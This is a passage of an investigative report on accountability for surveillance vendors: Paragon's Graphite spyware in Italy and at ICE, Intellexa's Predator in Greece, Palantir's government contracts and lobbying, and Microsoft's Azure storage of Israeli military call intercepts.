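Chicago's inspector general could examine ShotSpotter because the police had recorded what they found after each alert and the inspectors did not answer to the police. An inquiry into spyware seldom has either advantage. The usual buyer is an intelligence service that keeps its targets secret, and the prosecutors who might charge the vendor work for the same state as the buyer. That government may want to protect its supplier, or may prefer the supplier to take the blame if the surveillance turns out to be illegal.

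Italy investigated Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon Solutions. Greece investigated Predator, which is sold by Intellexa, a group of companies founded by a former Israeli intelligence commander. Like NSO's Pegasus, both programs secretly take over a phone. Italy admits that it bought Graphite, while Greek prosecutors concluded that no state agency had used Predator.

### Graphite in Italy

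In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). Those who came forward in Italy included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who work for a group that rescues migrants at sea.

Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, searched several phones for traces of the spyware and confirmed that the targets included two journalists and two activists, according to *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026). The traces on the journalists' phones pointed to the same Paragon customer but did not reveal its name. Forensic examiners can often tell which spyware product attacked a phone, but investigators usually need the customer's logs or the vendor's help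 to learn who ordered the attack.

Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, did see some logs. In its June 2025 report, it confirmed that Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies had both signed contracts with Paragon. According to the report, Graphite records each use on a server that the customer controls and Paragon cannot access, and the customer cannot delete the entries. The committee found that the agencies had lawfully monitored Casarini and Caccia. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that the activists dispute the justification. The committee found no sign that either agency had used Graphite against Cancellato.

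If the logs work as the committee described, they are real evidence for the finding about Cancellato. But the finding covers only the two agencies. Another customer, Italian or foreign, could have attacked his phone, and the committee could not search that customer's server. A week after the report came out, Citizen Lab announced that Graphite had also been used to target Ciro Pellegrino, a colleague of Cancellato's at Fanpage.

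Paragon and Italy disagree about who ended their contracts. Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it ended the contract after the Italian authorities declined its offer to help find out whether anyone had used the tool against a journalist, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Copasir said the agencies paused their use of Graphite and then ended the contracts. Italian intelligence officials said they had refused Paragon's offer because accepting it would have exposed secret work to a private foreign company.

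Both sides had reasons to say that they ended the contracts. A vendor looks more responsible if it dropped a customer over suspected abuse, and a government would rather not admit that its supplier dropped it. Sandvik cites a Wired report that Paragon cancelled both contracts instead of investigating, and that it has no technical means of detecting misuse. That is compatible with Paragon's version, because a company without access to its customers' logs needs their permission to investigate. Paragon also says that Graphite stops working within about 12 hours if it does not receive essential updates. If so, the company can cut off a customer quickly, but it has to learn of misuse from somebody else.

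Documents that Paragon wrote for an American customer cast some doubt on whether this ignorance is purely technical. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* quotes the company telling the buyer that its ethical principles are "hard coded" into its operations and software, and that its security team helps customers operate while "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution". Paragon had therefore invested in hiding its customers' identities. Police have legitimate reasons to want this, since a suspect who notices the spyware will change phones, but it also makes it harder for a journalist to discover which government was responsible.

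Italian prosecutors have made little visible progress. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reported in June 2026 that they had been investigating for more than a year and that Paragon had not answered the requests they sent through Israel. Much of the remaining evidence belongs to Italy's own intelligence services.

The Rome inquiry was still open in late November, when the German sea rescue group Sea-Watch asked prosecutors to add a complaint to it. Sea-Watch said that somebody had monitored its Italian spokesperson, Giorgia Linardi, for at least two months in 2021. According to Il Post's *L'ong Sea-Watch dice che la sua portavoce in Italia è stata spiata* (2026), two independent examinations confirmed the spyware infection but could not identify the program, so the case may not involve Paragon.

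### An American contract that stopped and restarted

Paragon also sold Graphite in the United States, where Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed on 27 March 2023, restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. Agencies may not make operational use of spyware that poses significant security or counterintelligence risks to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. They must also consider whether the vendor has acted to remove such risks, for example by cancelling contracts, so Paragon's claim to have dropped Italy as a customer could count in its favour with US agencies.

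ICE awarded Paragon a $2 million contract in September 2024 without inviting competing bids. The Biden administration halted work the next month while it checked whether the purchase complied with the executive order. Senator Gary Peters gave these dates in a letter published by the Senate homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026).

Paragon was sold during the pause. In late 2024 Israeli media reported that AE Industrial Partners, a Florida private equity firm, had bought it to merge it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) found a former senior CIA executive and a former chief of staff of the US Army on the board of a company linked to REDLattice. The purchase made it easier to argue that no foreign power controlled the vendor. But the order also requires agencies to consider what foreign customers had already done with Graphite, and the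 purchase did not change that.

In August 2025 the Trump administration let the contract resume. On 1 April 2026 ICE (2026) told Representative Summer Lee that its investigators had approval to use "cutting-edge technological tools" against foreign terrorist organisations that rely on encrypted messages, particularly those trafficking fentanyl. The agency's acting head certified that "the specific tool" posed none of the significant risks listed in the order. The letter did not name Graphite or Paragon.

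By then the contract had ended, at least on paper. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) found a procurement notice that closed it out on 20 January. In May the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, but would not say whether agents could still use Paragon's tools, perhaps through another supplier. ICE may have switched to a different company's spyware or moved Graphite into a contract that is harder to find. Nobody outside the government knows whether ICE ever hacked a phone with Graphite.

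The executive order did delay the purchase by ten months, but its weakness is that the agency that wants the spyware also certifies that it is safe. A later administration can reach a different conclusion about the same product, and neither administration has to publish its reasoning.

### Congress asks, and the customer decides what to answer

Members of Congress have tried to check that reasoning, with little success. In October 2025, Lee and two colleagues wrote to ask for ICE's records on spyware, a list of its targets and its legal justification, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Demand Answers on ICE's Use of Israeli Spyware*. ICE replied almost six months later but did not include a list of targets. Peters's staff requested a briefing in December and again in January. By 23 July they had received no substantive answer, and Peters sent ICE eleven requests, including one for the number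 of times it had targeted Americans with Graphite.

The vendor was no more forthcoming. Staff for Senator Ron Wyden spent weeks trying to arrange a briefing with AE Industrial, but the firm stopped responding, Michigan Public reports. On 21 August Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review government hacking. They complained that the government publishes annual reports on wiretaps but not on hacking (Starks, 2026, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*). The members asking these questions were all Democrats, whose party was in the minority in both chambers in 2026 and so normally could not force an agency or a company to answer.

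Since November 2026, an executive order has required federal contractors to report requests from Congress to the government and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*). The order covers contractors in general, not only spyware vendors. A government can reasonably object if a supplier hands over secrets that are not the supplier's own. But the rule also lets the government, as the customer, control evidence that might embarrass it, and gives vendors that are reluctant to answer Congress a respectable excuse not to.

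Journalists have used freedom of information law instead. After 404 Media sued ICE, the agency identified 673 pages of possibly relevant records and at first released 77, most of them heavily redacted. ICE had given Paragon a chance to request redactions, and many of the redactions cited trade secrets or law enforcement.

A stock market listing may make public some information that Congress could not obtain. REDLattice plans to list its shares on Nasdaq around the end of 2026, which would make Paragon part of a public company. The combined business earned $267 million in the year to June, 29% more than in the year before. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Smalley that disclosure rules and shareholder votes would make accountability easier, though Roberts also thought the listing was a bad sign for efforts to limit the spread of spyware. Company filings describe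 revenue and legal risks, but they probably won't show whose phones customers searched, because investors rarely need to know that.

### Predator in Greece

The Greek scandal began in 2022. Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the centre-left party PASOK, said they had been targets of Predator. The national intelligence service, EYP, had also put both men under conventional phone surveillance. The head of EYP lost his job, as did Grigoris Dimitriadis, a nephew and senior aide of Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis. The government maintained that it had never bought or used Predator.

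The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Greece had confirmed licensing Intellexa to export Predator, including to Madagascar. A full investigation of Intellexa would therefore have to cover the government's own decisions, although an export licence does not prove that Greece was also a customer.

In July 2024 the office of the Supreme Court prosecutor announced that its inquiry had found no evidence that EYP, the police or any other state agency had used Predator, and it shelved that part of the case. It recommended charges against four private individuals, only for minor offences.

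Critics found this hard to believe because the two kinds of surveillance overlapped. Investigators had identified 87 people who received messages designed to infect their phones with Predator, and according to Greek press reports EYP had been monitoring roughly a third of them by conventional means. Two organisations could have chosen many of the same people independently, since the targets included ministers, officers and journalists, whom any spy interested in Greek politics might choose. The overlap is a good reason to examine the state's role closely, but it does not prove that EYP operated the spyware.

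On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted all four defendants of hacking, misusing personal data and violating the confidentiality of communications. They were Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder; Sara Hamou, Dilian's former wife and business partner; Felix Bitzios, an executive; and Yiannis Lavranos, a security businessman. Rijtano calls the verdict the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences while they appeal. In November the appeal was still pending, and nobody had identified who ordered the surveillance.

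The convictions also made it possible to seek damages from the company. In July, eight victims sued Intellexa and people they believe are connected with it, seeking €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). The same month, an Athens court rejected Dimitriadis's second lawsuit against a journalist who had covered the scandal, as Simits reports in *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide's second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist* (2026).

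### The vendor names its customer

Intellexa's founder, Dilian, then contradicted the prosecutors, saying in a document filed with an Israeli court that he had sold Predator to the Greek authorities. Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for Koukakis and other victims, used the statement to ask the Supreme Court prosecutor to reopen the shelved case (Carassava, 2026, *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*). PASOK took the filing to mean that Dilian had sold the system to the state and had no part in its use (Skai.gr, 2026, *ΠΑΣΟΚ*).

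NSO used the same defence in California, arguing that it only supplied the spyware and the government operated it. Dilian had an obvious motive to offer this defence after a conviction, so the filing is weak evidence unless contracts, payments or witnesses support it. But a sale to a government leaves records, so prosecutors could test the claim by asking for the invoice, the delivery papers and the names of the officials who attended training.

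The defence might not have helped Dilian much even if it were true. Greece did not pass a law providing for state use of such spyware until December 2022, after the surveillance in this case. A vendor who sold it to the state before then could have been an accomplice rather than the sole offender, and officials could have been prosecuted with him, which would have been worse for the government than for him.

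The state has since distanced itself further from its alleged supplier. In September a senior EYP officer filed an espionage complaint against the four businesspeople, according to *Makers Predator-spyware aangeklaagd voor spionage* (2026) on Parakalo, a blog on Greek affairs. But in a November interview Kesses, the victims' lawyer, described evidence of links between Intellexa and EYP, gaps in the prosecutors' inquiry and political pressure in favour of the convicted, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). No court has accepted these claims.

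### American sanctions on Intellexa

The United States acted against Intellexa long before the Greek court did. In July 2023 the Commerce Department put several Intellexa companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Dilian, Hamou and five companies, saying that customers had used Predator against Americans, including government officials, journalists and policy experts. It added more people and another company that September. Treasury sanctions are more severe than export restrictions because they freeze any property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with those listed.

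Sanctions on the founder suited Intellexa's structure, which *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. A fine on one company in such a group may achieve little if another can take over its contracts, whereas sanctions on the founder affect every company the founder owns or runs.

In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people from the sanctions list, including Hamou, whom the Greek court convicted two months later. It said they had asked for reconsideration and shown that they had separated themselves from Intellexa. Dilian stayed on the list. Maria Villegas Bravo of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Michigan Public that the removals were "a real backslide". Sanctions are supposed to change behaviour, so lifting them from someone who has left the business can make sense. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence of the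 separation, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was genuine.

The US government took its strongest measures against Intellexa, the vendor of Predator. No public evidence suggests that the government bought Predator, and it had little to lose by punishing the company. By contrast, it paused a purchase from Paragon and later completed it. The comparison is imperfect, because a new president took office in between and Predator's customers had targeted American officials.

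### Who protected whom

In Italy, the customer's admission probably helped Paragon. Once the parliamentary committee had accepted that the agencies had legally bought Graphite and legally monitored Casarini and Caccia, there was little basis for accusing Paragon over those two men. The attacks on the journalists remain unexplained, and in that case the secrecy of Paragon's customers protects both the company and whoever was responsible. Paragon lost two contracts, but prosecutors had not publicly charged it by late 2026, and its revenue was growing.

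Intellexa's executives had no such help. Either the Greek prosecutors were right, and the vendor's own people took part in the crime with no state customer to protect them, or the state avoided blame by denying the purchase, and the convictions placed all of it on the sellers. The public evidence does not settle which happened. It is difficult to see why four businesspeople would spy on an opposition leader for their own purposes, though they could have been working for a private client. The prosecutors' account therefore still requires someone who wanted the information, and that person was not identified at trial.

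A vendor can share in its customer's protection only while the customer is willing to acknowledge their relationship. A secret contract helps the vendor until someone asks about a crime, when the secrecy lets the government disown the sale. Dilian was in the position of a contractor who says he was following instructions when the only people who could confirm them deny giving them.

Casarini and Caccia know which government monitored them, but a committee told them the surveillance was lawful. Koukakis won a conviction after almost five years and still does not know who wanted his messages. Victims in Spain and Hungary have done no better. Rijtano reports that the authorities there have cited national security to withhold even basic information.

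One remedy would be an investigator outside the government that may have bought the spyware. In June 2023 the European Parliament recommended an independent laboratory to examine phones for court cases, an EU fund for victims' legal costs, and access for independent bodies to the data needed to investigate abuse. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament's spyware inquiry, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done". A laboratory could extend Citizen Lab's work, but it too would be unable to read the logs on the customer's server unless national governments gave it that right. According to Sophie in 't Veld, the inquiry's former rapporteur, governments refused to cooperate even with the parliament's inquiry, saying that spyware was a matter of national security.

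A change of government can also put the investigation in the hands of people who didn't buy the spyware. Poland began seriously investigating its earlier use of Pegasus after the ruling party lost power in 2023. Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign when his phone was infected, says that the operators obtained 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast altered versions of his conversations. The new authorities had strong political reasons to pursue the case, but the criminal investigations were still moving slowly in November 2026.

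## Palantir: lobbying, public reputation and access to records

Palantir Technologies, an American software company, names many of its government customers and uses them to promote itself, whereas no government would admit to buying Intellexa's spyware. Legislators, journalists, investors and groups seeking public records have put more pressure on Palantir than lawsuits by injured people have.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started Palantir after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought software like PayPal's fraud detection could help find terrorists, and Prospect reports that he wanted to give the US government the best surveillance tools while building in safeguards against abuse. The intelligence agencies' investment arm put in about $2 million early on, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The US government therefore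 backed Palantir before becoming a large customer.

### How the software joins records

Government agencies tend to keep records in many separate systems. Palantir's main product, Foundry, joins these systems so staff can search them together. Suppose an immigration file lists an "Ana M. Ruiz", a payroll file lists an "Ana Ruiz", and a licence plate reader has photographed a car registered at her address. Somebody must decide which details, perhaps the date of birth and the address, have to match before the software treats the two names as one person. An officer can then see her employer, home and car on one screen. If the matching rule is too loose, the screen may show another woman's record as hers.

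Gotham, a product for armed forces and intelligence agencies, uses the combined data to help identify targets and decide which forces and weapons to send. The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone and satellite footage. The system now also draws on phone locations, social media and radar. Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) lists Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen among the places where it has had a role. Palantir also built a case management system for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, that compiles reports on people whom officers might detain or deport.

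### What governments pay

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, puts Palantir's American defence revenue at $903 million in the 2025 fiscal year, up from $15 million in 2011. Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, received $76 billion. But Palantir's defence revenue typically grew by 54% a year between 2016 and 2025, the fifth-fastest rate among the hundred largest contractors.

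Headlines about Palantir's contracts usually give the maximum that an agency may spend. The table compares that maximum with the money agencies had committed on five contracts, using Toh and Ayoub's figures.

| Customer and purpose | Start | Committed ($ million) | Maximum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army: software licences under a single agreement | 2025 | 71 | 10,000 |
| Army and Pentagon AI office: Maven Smart System | 2024 | 293 | 1,275 |
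| Space Force: data platform | 2025 | 32 | 359 |
| Army: logistics and readiness platform | 2019 | 550 | 571 |
| ICE: case management | 2022 | 139 | 159 |

The Army's ten-year agreement, which replaced 75 separate contracts, had produced less than 1% of its $10 billion maximum. But agencies had committed almost all the money available under the two oldest contracts in the table, so a high maximum can become revenue.

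Spending plans have grown since the study. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to the Maven system (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). In September the Army awarded Palantir another $48.1 million to modernise ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

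Palantir also sells to European public bodies. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the English health service, awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. Police in several German states use Palantir's software.

### "The customer decides"

Palantir defends itself publicly by saying that it does not collect or sell personal data, and that its customers own their data and decide who may use it and for what. When The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration was using Palantir to compile data on Americans, the company called the report "blatantly untrue". Karp, its chief executive, said the company was "not surveilling Americans", according to Semafor's *Destroy the ring*.

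The company also presents its choice of customers as a moral position. In the prospectus for its 2020 stock market listing, Karp wrote of Palantir's loyalty to its government partners, "We have chosen sides". On this view, an elected government is entitled to good software, and a supplier that picked which lawful policies to support would be putting its own judgement above the voters'. *Palantir's growing role in the Trump administration* (Allyn, 2025) reports that the company has also justified its contracts by saying it is nonpartisan and has worked for several administrations.

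Data ownership carries some legal weight. Clearview built its own database of faces before any police force asked for a search, and the British judges counted this against it. Palantir mostly works on records that its customers already hold or buy, so privacy law tends to place the main duties on the customer. In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg on automated analysis of police data. Police in Hesse were using Palantir's software, but the court ruled on the states' laws, not on the company. The court did hold the government responsible, and Hesse's legislature had to write narrower rules.

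Critics reply that a customer with formal control may have little control in practice. In September 2025 an Army memo identified "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system developed by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other companies. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Army could not control what users could see or do, because the system was a "black box". The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. The memo is weak evidence about Palantir's established products, because this was an early system with several suppliers. But it is direct evidence from a customer that owning the data did not give the Army control over access.

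Design also affects how officials use their control. An immigration officer who once needed three requests to three agencies may now need one search, and the order of the results affects whom the officer looks at first. Palantir can fairly say that it did not order anyone's deportation, but it has a weaker case for denying that it influenced how many people officers could find, since agencies buy the software to find more people faster. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements, according to NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* (2025).

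Dependence on one supplier further weakens the customer's control. An agency that dislikes a feature can threaten to leave, but it would have to rebuild years of connections between its records and retrain its staff. Toh and Ayoub compare the risk to the F-35 fighter, where an early decision to leave maintenance to Lockheed Martin made it hard for the Pentagon to oversee repairs and control costs. Some of Palantir's potential rivals also rely on it. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI use its technology for key components, and Anthropic has supplied its AI model to the military partly through Palantir's systems.

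The question of responsibility would be most serious after a mistaken strike. A Maven user might act on a target that one company's model detected, another company's software displayed and a military analyst approved. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not settle how to divide responsibility between operators, commanders and commercial developers. The Pentagon's procedure for investigating civilian harm does not address the role of AI either. Palantir's defence is that the customer decides, but this leaves victims relying on a customer that has no settled way to examine the software's part in a decision.

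### Taking the Army to court

Palantir's best-documented influence on its customer came through a lawsuit. In 2016 the Army planned to pay a contractor to develop a new version of its battlefield intelligence system. Palantir argued that the Army had not properly checked whether an existing commercial product would meet its needs, as a 1994 procurement law required. That October, Judge Marian Blank Horn of the US Court of Federal Claims agreed and stopped the Army from going ahead until it had checked. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018.

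The lawsuit gave Palantir a chance to compete, but the court did not order the Army to buy anything from it. The Army ran a competition between Palantir and Raytheon, a traditional defence contractor, and chose Palantir in 2019. Palantir made the Army obey the law through a public procedure in which the Army could respond, which is hard to call an escape from accountability.

However, the same commercial status has loosened financial oversight of the company. Contractors normally have to certify their cost and pricing data on large deals without enough price competition, so that the government can tell whether it is overpaying. Commercial products are exempt because an open market is supposed to keep their prices down. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has applied the exemption to licences for the Maven system. They doubt that it fits, because military versions need features that few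 private buyers want, such as the handling of classified information.

Being a commercial supplier could hurt Palantir in an injury case, because the *Boyle* defence generally does not cover stock products.

### Lobbyists, appointees and a lieutenant colonel

Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2020, while Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million. For every $1,000 of defence revenue, Palantir spent nearly $5 on lobbying and Lockheed about 15 cents. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Palantir also lobbies on civilian business and even a small contractor needs some lobbyists. But it still suggests that Palantir is lobbying for contracts it hopes to win as well as those it has.

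Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine other AI companies with Pentagon work and found that their spending on defence lobbying had also risen, from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year over a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

People move between Palantir and the government. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that the company had hired veterans of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. Jacob Helberg moved from senior adviser at Palantir to under secretary of state. Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, was due to return to Palantir when he left office, according to a report cited by Vincent. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon appointed Palantir's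 Theo Wold to a 15-member board that advises it on defence policy.

In 2025 the Army also commissioned Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as a lieutenant colonel in a new reserve unit, where he and executives from other technology companies advise the Army on AI strategy. The Army says they will not be involved in its contracts with private companies, but Toh and Ayoub warn that their advice could still increase demand for their employers' products. For example, an officer could help Palantir by persuading the Army that it needs more data analysis, even without mentioning the company.

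Recent hires suggest that Palantir wants allies among Democrats. In June 2026, according to Legis1, it registered Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator from Alaska, to lobby on defence and technology; the registration listed no particular bill. It has also hired two lobbyists with Democratic backgrounds from the firm Ferox Strategies, one of whom told NOTUS that the prevailing account of Palantir in Washington "is not accurate". *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* (Garrett, 2026) reports that the company hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, in November as it prepared for scrutiny in the Congress that meets in January.

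All of this is evidence of access. Showing influence would require connecting what a lobbyist or former employee did to what an official then decided, and the public record seldom allows that. In 2023, for example, Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many procurement rules. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them one of two preferred ways to buy software. But several other companies and investors had lobbied for the same change, and Pentagon officials had been expanding these agreements for years.

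### A memo called "Funding Palantir"

On 4 August 2026, in a one-page memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir", deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon officials to spend up to $243.9 million on Palantir's services by the end of March 2027. He also told them to look for more money for the company through 2028. Feinberg credited Palantir with helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. The memo did not identify which products the money would buy.

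Federal agencies normally have to invite competing bids or document a legal reason not to, such as urgency or the lack of another supplier. *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Feinberg cited no such reason. Officials could still supply one when they sign the contracts, so the memo alone does not prove that anyone broke the rules. But they would be justifying a choice their superior had already made.

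Two unnamed sources told Vincent that the memo was influenced by Business Operators for National Defense, a Pentagon programme that brings private-sector executives into military procurement. An official said such memos were standard practice and not exclusive to any vendor, but declined to give an example involving another company. The memo comes closer to documenting influence than lobbying spending does, because it records a decision in Palantir's favour. But it does not establish who asked for that decision, including whether Palantir did.

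Much of the same evidence would exist if Palantir's software were simply the best available, because good products win repeat orders and officials who have used them may want to work for the company. A competition would help to show whether Palantir won its contracts on merit or through favour, so the lack of one matters even if Palantir would have won.

### New Orleans and the missing contract vote

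Palantir avoided a public debate in New Orleans by supplying its software as a charitable donation, which meant the agreement never went through public procurement. The journalist Ali Winston reported in The Verge in February 2018 that the city's police had been using the software since 2012 to identify people likely to commit violence or become victims of it. The software traced links between people using criminal histories, social media and ties to known gang members. Key members of the city council told Winston that they had not known the city had any relationship with Palantir.

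The mayor's administration had agreed to the arrangement, so part of the elected government knew about it. But residents whom the software flagged could not complain about the programme, because they had never heard of it. Palantir gained a working example to describe to other police forces.

Publicity ended the arrangement. About two weeks after the article appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement, which had just expired. Secrecy had protected the company for six years, better than any argument about who owned the data, until a reporter obtained the documents.

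### Asking the agencies for records

Researchers who want to know what Palantir does for the federal government usually have to ask its customers, because the Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies, not companies. On 21 April 2026 American Oversight, a group that uses public-records law to investigate the government, sued ICE, the Department of Homeland Security, the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It said they had failed to produce records it had requested about their use of Palantir's tools.

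The group wants the agencies' contracts with Palantir, messages between the company and senior officials, and any rules on sharing sensitive personal data. Without these documents, outsiders can't test the claim that customers control how the software works. Palantir doesn't have to defend the suit or pay for it. If the group wins, the agencies may still black out passages they regard as trade secrets, as ICE did with Paragon's records.

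In June 2025 ten Democrats in Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wrote directly to Palantir to ask about reports that it was helping the tax service build a searchable "mega-database" for use across the government (Senator Markey's office, *Right-Wing Aligned Tech Company Is Assisting Trump in Likely Mass Violations*, 2025). In their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), they warned that such a database might violate laws that Congress had strengthened after President Nixon used tax records against political enemies. Palantir denied the newspaper report behind the letter. The agencies have said nothing, so the public has no way to judge who is right.

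Palantir could disclose more than it does without exposing anyone's personal data. For instance, it could publish the kinds of records each civilian agency connects and the limits the agency has set. Its customers might object, and military contracts would need exceptions. But Palantir relies on its safeguards for its reputation, so it has a good reason to ask those customers for permission.

### Palantir against Republik

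Palantir has also tried to change what the press publishes about its government work. Republik, a small Swiss online magazine, reported with the research collective WAV on the company's long, unsuccessful efforts to sell to Swiss federal authorities. Palantir asked the magazine to publish its replies and, when Republik refused, went to the Commercial Court of Zurich.

Palantir did not sue for defamation, which would have put the truth of the articles in dispute. Swiss law gives people and companies a right of reply to factual statements about them in the media, and a court can decide if the publication refuses. The reply must be short and keep to the facts of the story. A Palantir spokeswoman described the right as a way to give the public "balanced information", according to heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"*.

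On 12 June 2026 the court rejected 22 of Palantir's 23 counts. On the remaining count, Republik had to print a short reply disputing its statement that Foundry had originally been developed for American counter-insurgency operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Palantir had to pay 95% of the SFr9,000 court costs and SFr9,900 towards the magazine's legal expenses, the Financial Times (2026) reported. The company welcomed the one count it had won and decided not to appeal, according to Swissinfo's *Palantir accepts ruling in dispute with Swiss magazine Republik* (2026).

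The ruling does not establish that Republik's reporting was true, since a right-of-reply demand can fail because the proposed text is too long or argues with an opinion. Masnick and Cushing therefore go too far when they say in *Palantir stories* that everything Republik reported was true. Their view that the case was an attempt to intimidate critics is more persuasive, because the bill of about SFr18,450 is trivial for Palantir, while the journalists had to spend months defending themselves against 23 separate demands. The International Press Institute, in *Switzerland*, welcomes the ruling as a limit on using the right of reply against investigative reporting.

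The case also brought the articles to readers who had never heard of Republik. The legal argument did not involve Palantir's government customers, but the company least wanted to discuss its failure to win some governments as customers.

### Customers who say no

Swiss officials refused Palantir partly because American law can compel American companies to give the US government access to data, even when the servers are in Switzerland. According to *The Hat in the Square*, an opinion article in Fair Observer, the Swiss assessment treated this as an inherent feature of the product, not a risk officials could manage. Any American supplier would face the same objection, but Palantir's close ties to the US military and intelligence agencies make it harder to answer, so ties that help the company in Washington can lose it sales elsewhere.

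Some investors and former staff have objected too. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold its Palantir shares, worth about $24 million, in 2024 because of Palantir's work for Israel. In May 2025 thirteen former employees, one of them from the privacy and civil liberties team, condemned Palantir's work for the Trump administration. Juan Sebastián Pinto, a former employee, said that the company had long deflected criticism by claiming to support Western values, according to NPR's *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025). If he is right, critics can now use that claim to hold the company to those values.

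Legislators outside the Democratic Party have also raised concerns. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told Semafor that it was fair to ask whether protections would hold with "the wrong people in government". In July 2025, when doctors were criticising Palantir's NHS contract, a British parliamentary committee questioned the company's UK head, Louis Mosley. A company that sold the same software only to factories and banks would probably have faced few of these questions.

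The scrutiny has not visibly slowed Palantir's American business. ICE agreed to its $30 million deal in April 2025, the former employees published their letter in May, and the ten members of Congress wrote in June. At the end of July, the Army signed the agreement worth up to $10 billion.

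## Microsoft in Israel and Anthropic at the Pentagon: vendors that restricted military customers

Palantir answers its critics by saying that customers decide how to use its software. Microsoft and Anthropic each told a military customer that certain uses were off limits. Most vendors in trouble have been defending something their customer wanted, so these two disputes test whether a state customer still protects a vendor that refuses it. If that protection were unconditional, a vendor could set limits and lose nothing, but if it lasts only while the vendor cooperates, refusing should harm the vendor.

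### Phone calls in a Dutch data centre

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, had reportedly collected calls from across Gaza and the West Bank under the slogan "a million calls an hour". By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

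Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after earlier press reports and protests by its staff. In May 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. This weakened the finding, because the review would probably have missed any harmful use there.

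Although a cloud provider normally can't read its customers' files, it records how much storage each customer rents, in which country, and which other services the customer uses, because it has to bill for them. After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers used Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, without opening the unit's files, and confirmed parts of the Guardian's report, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft presumably already had much of that information in May.

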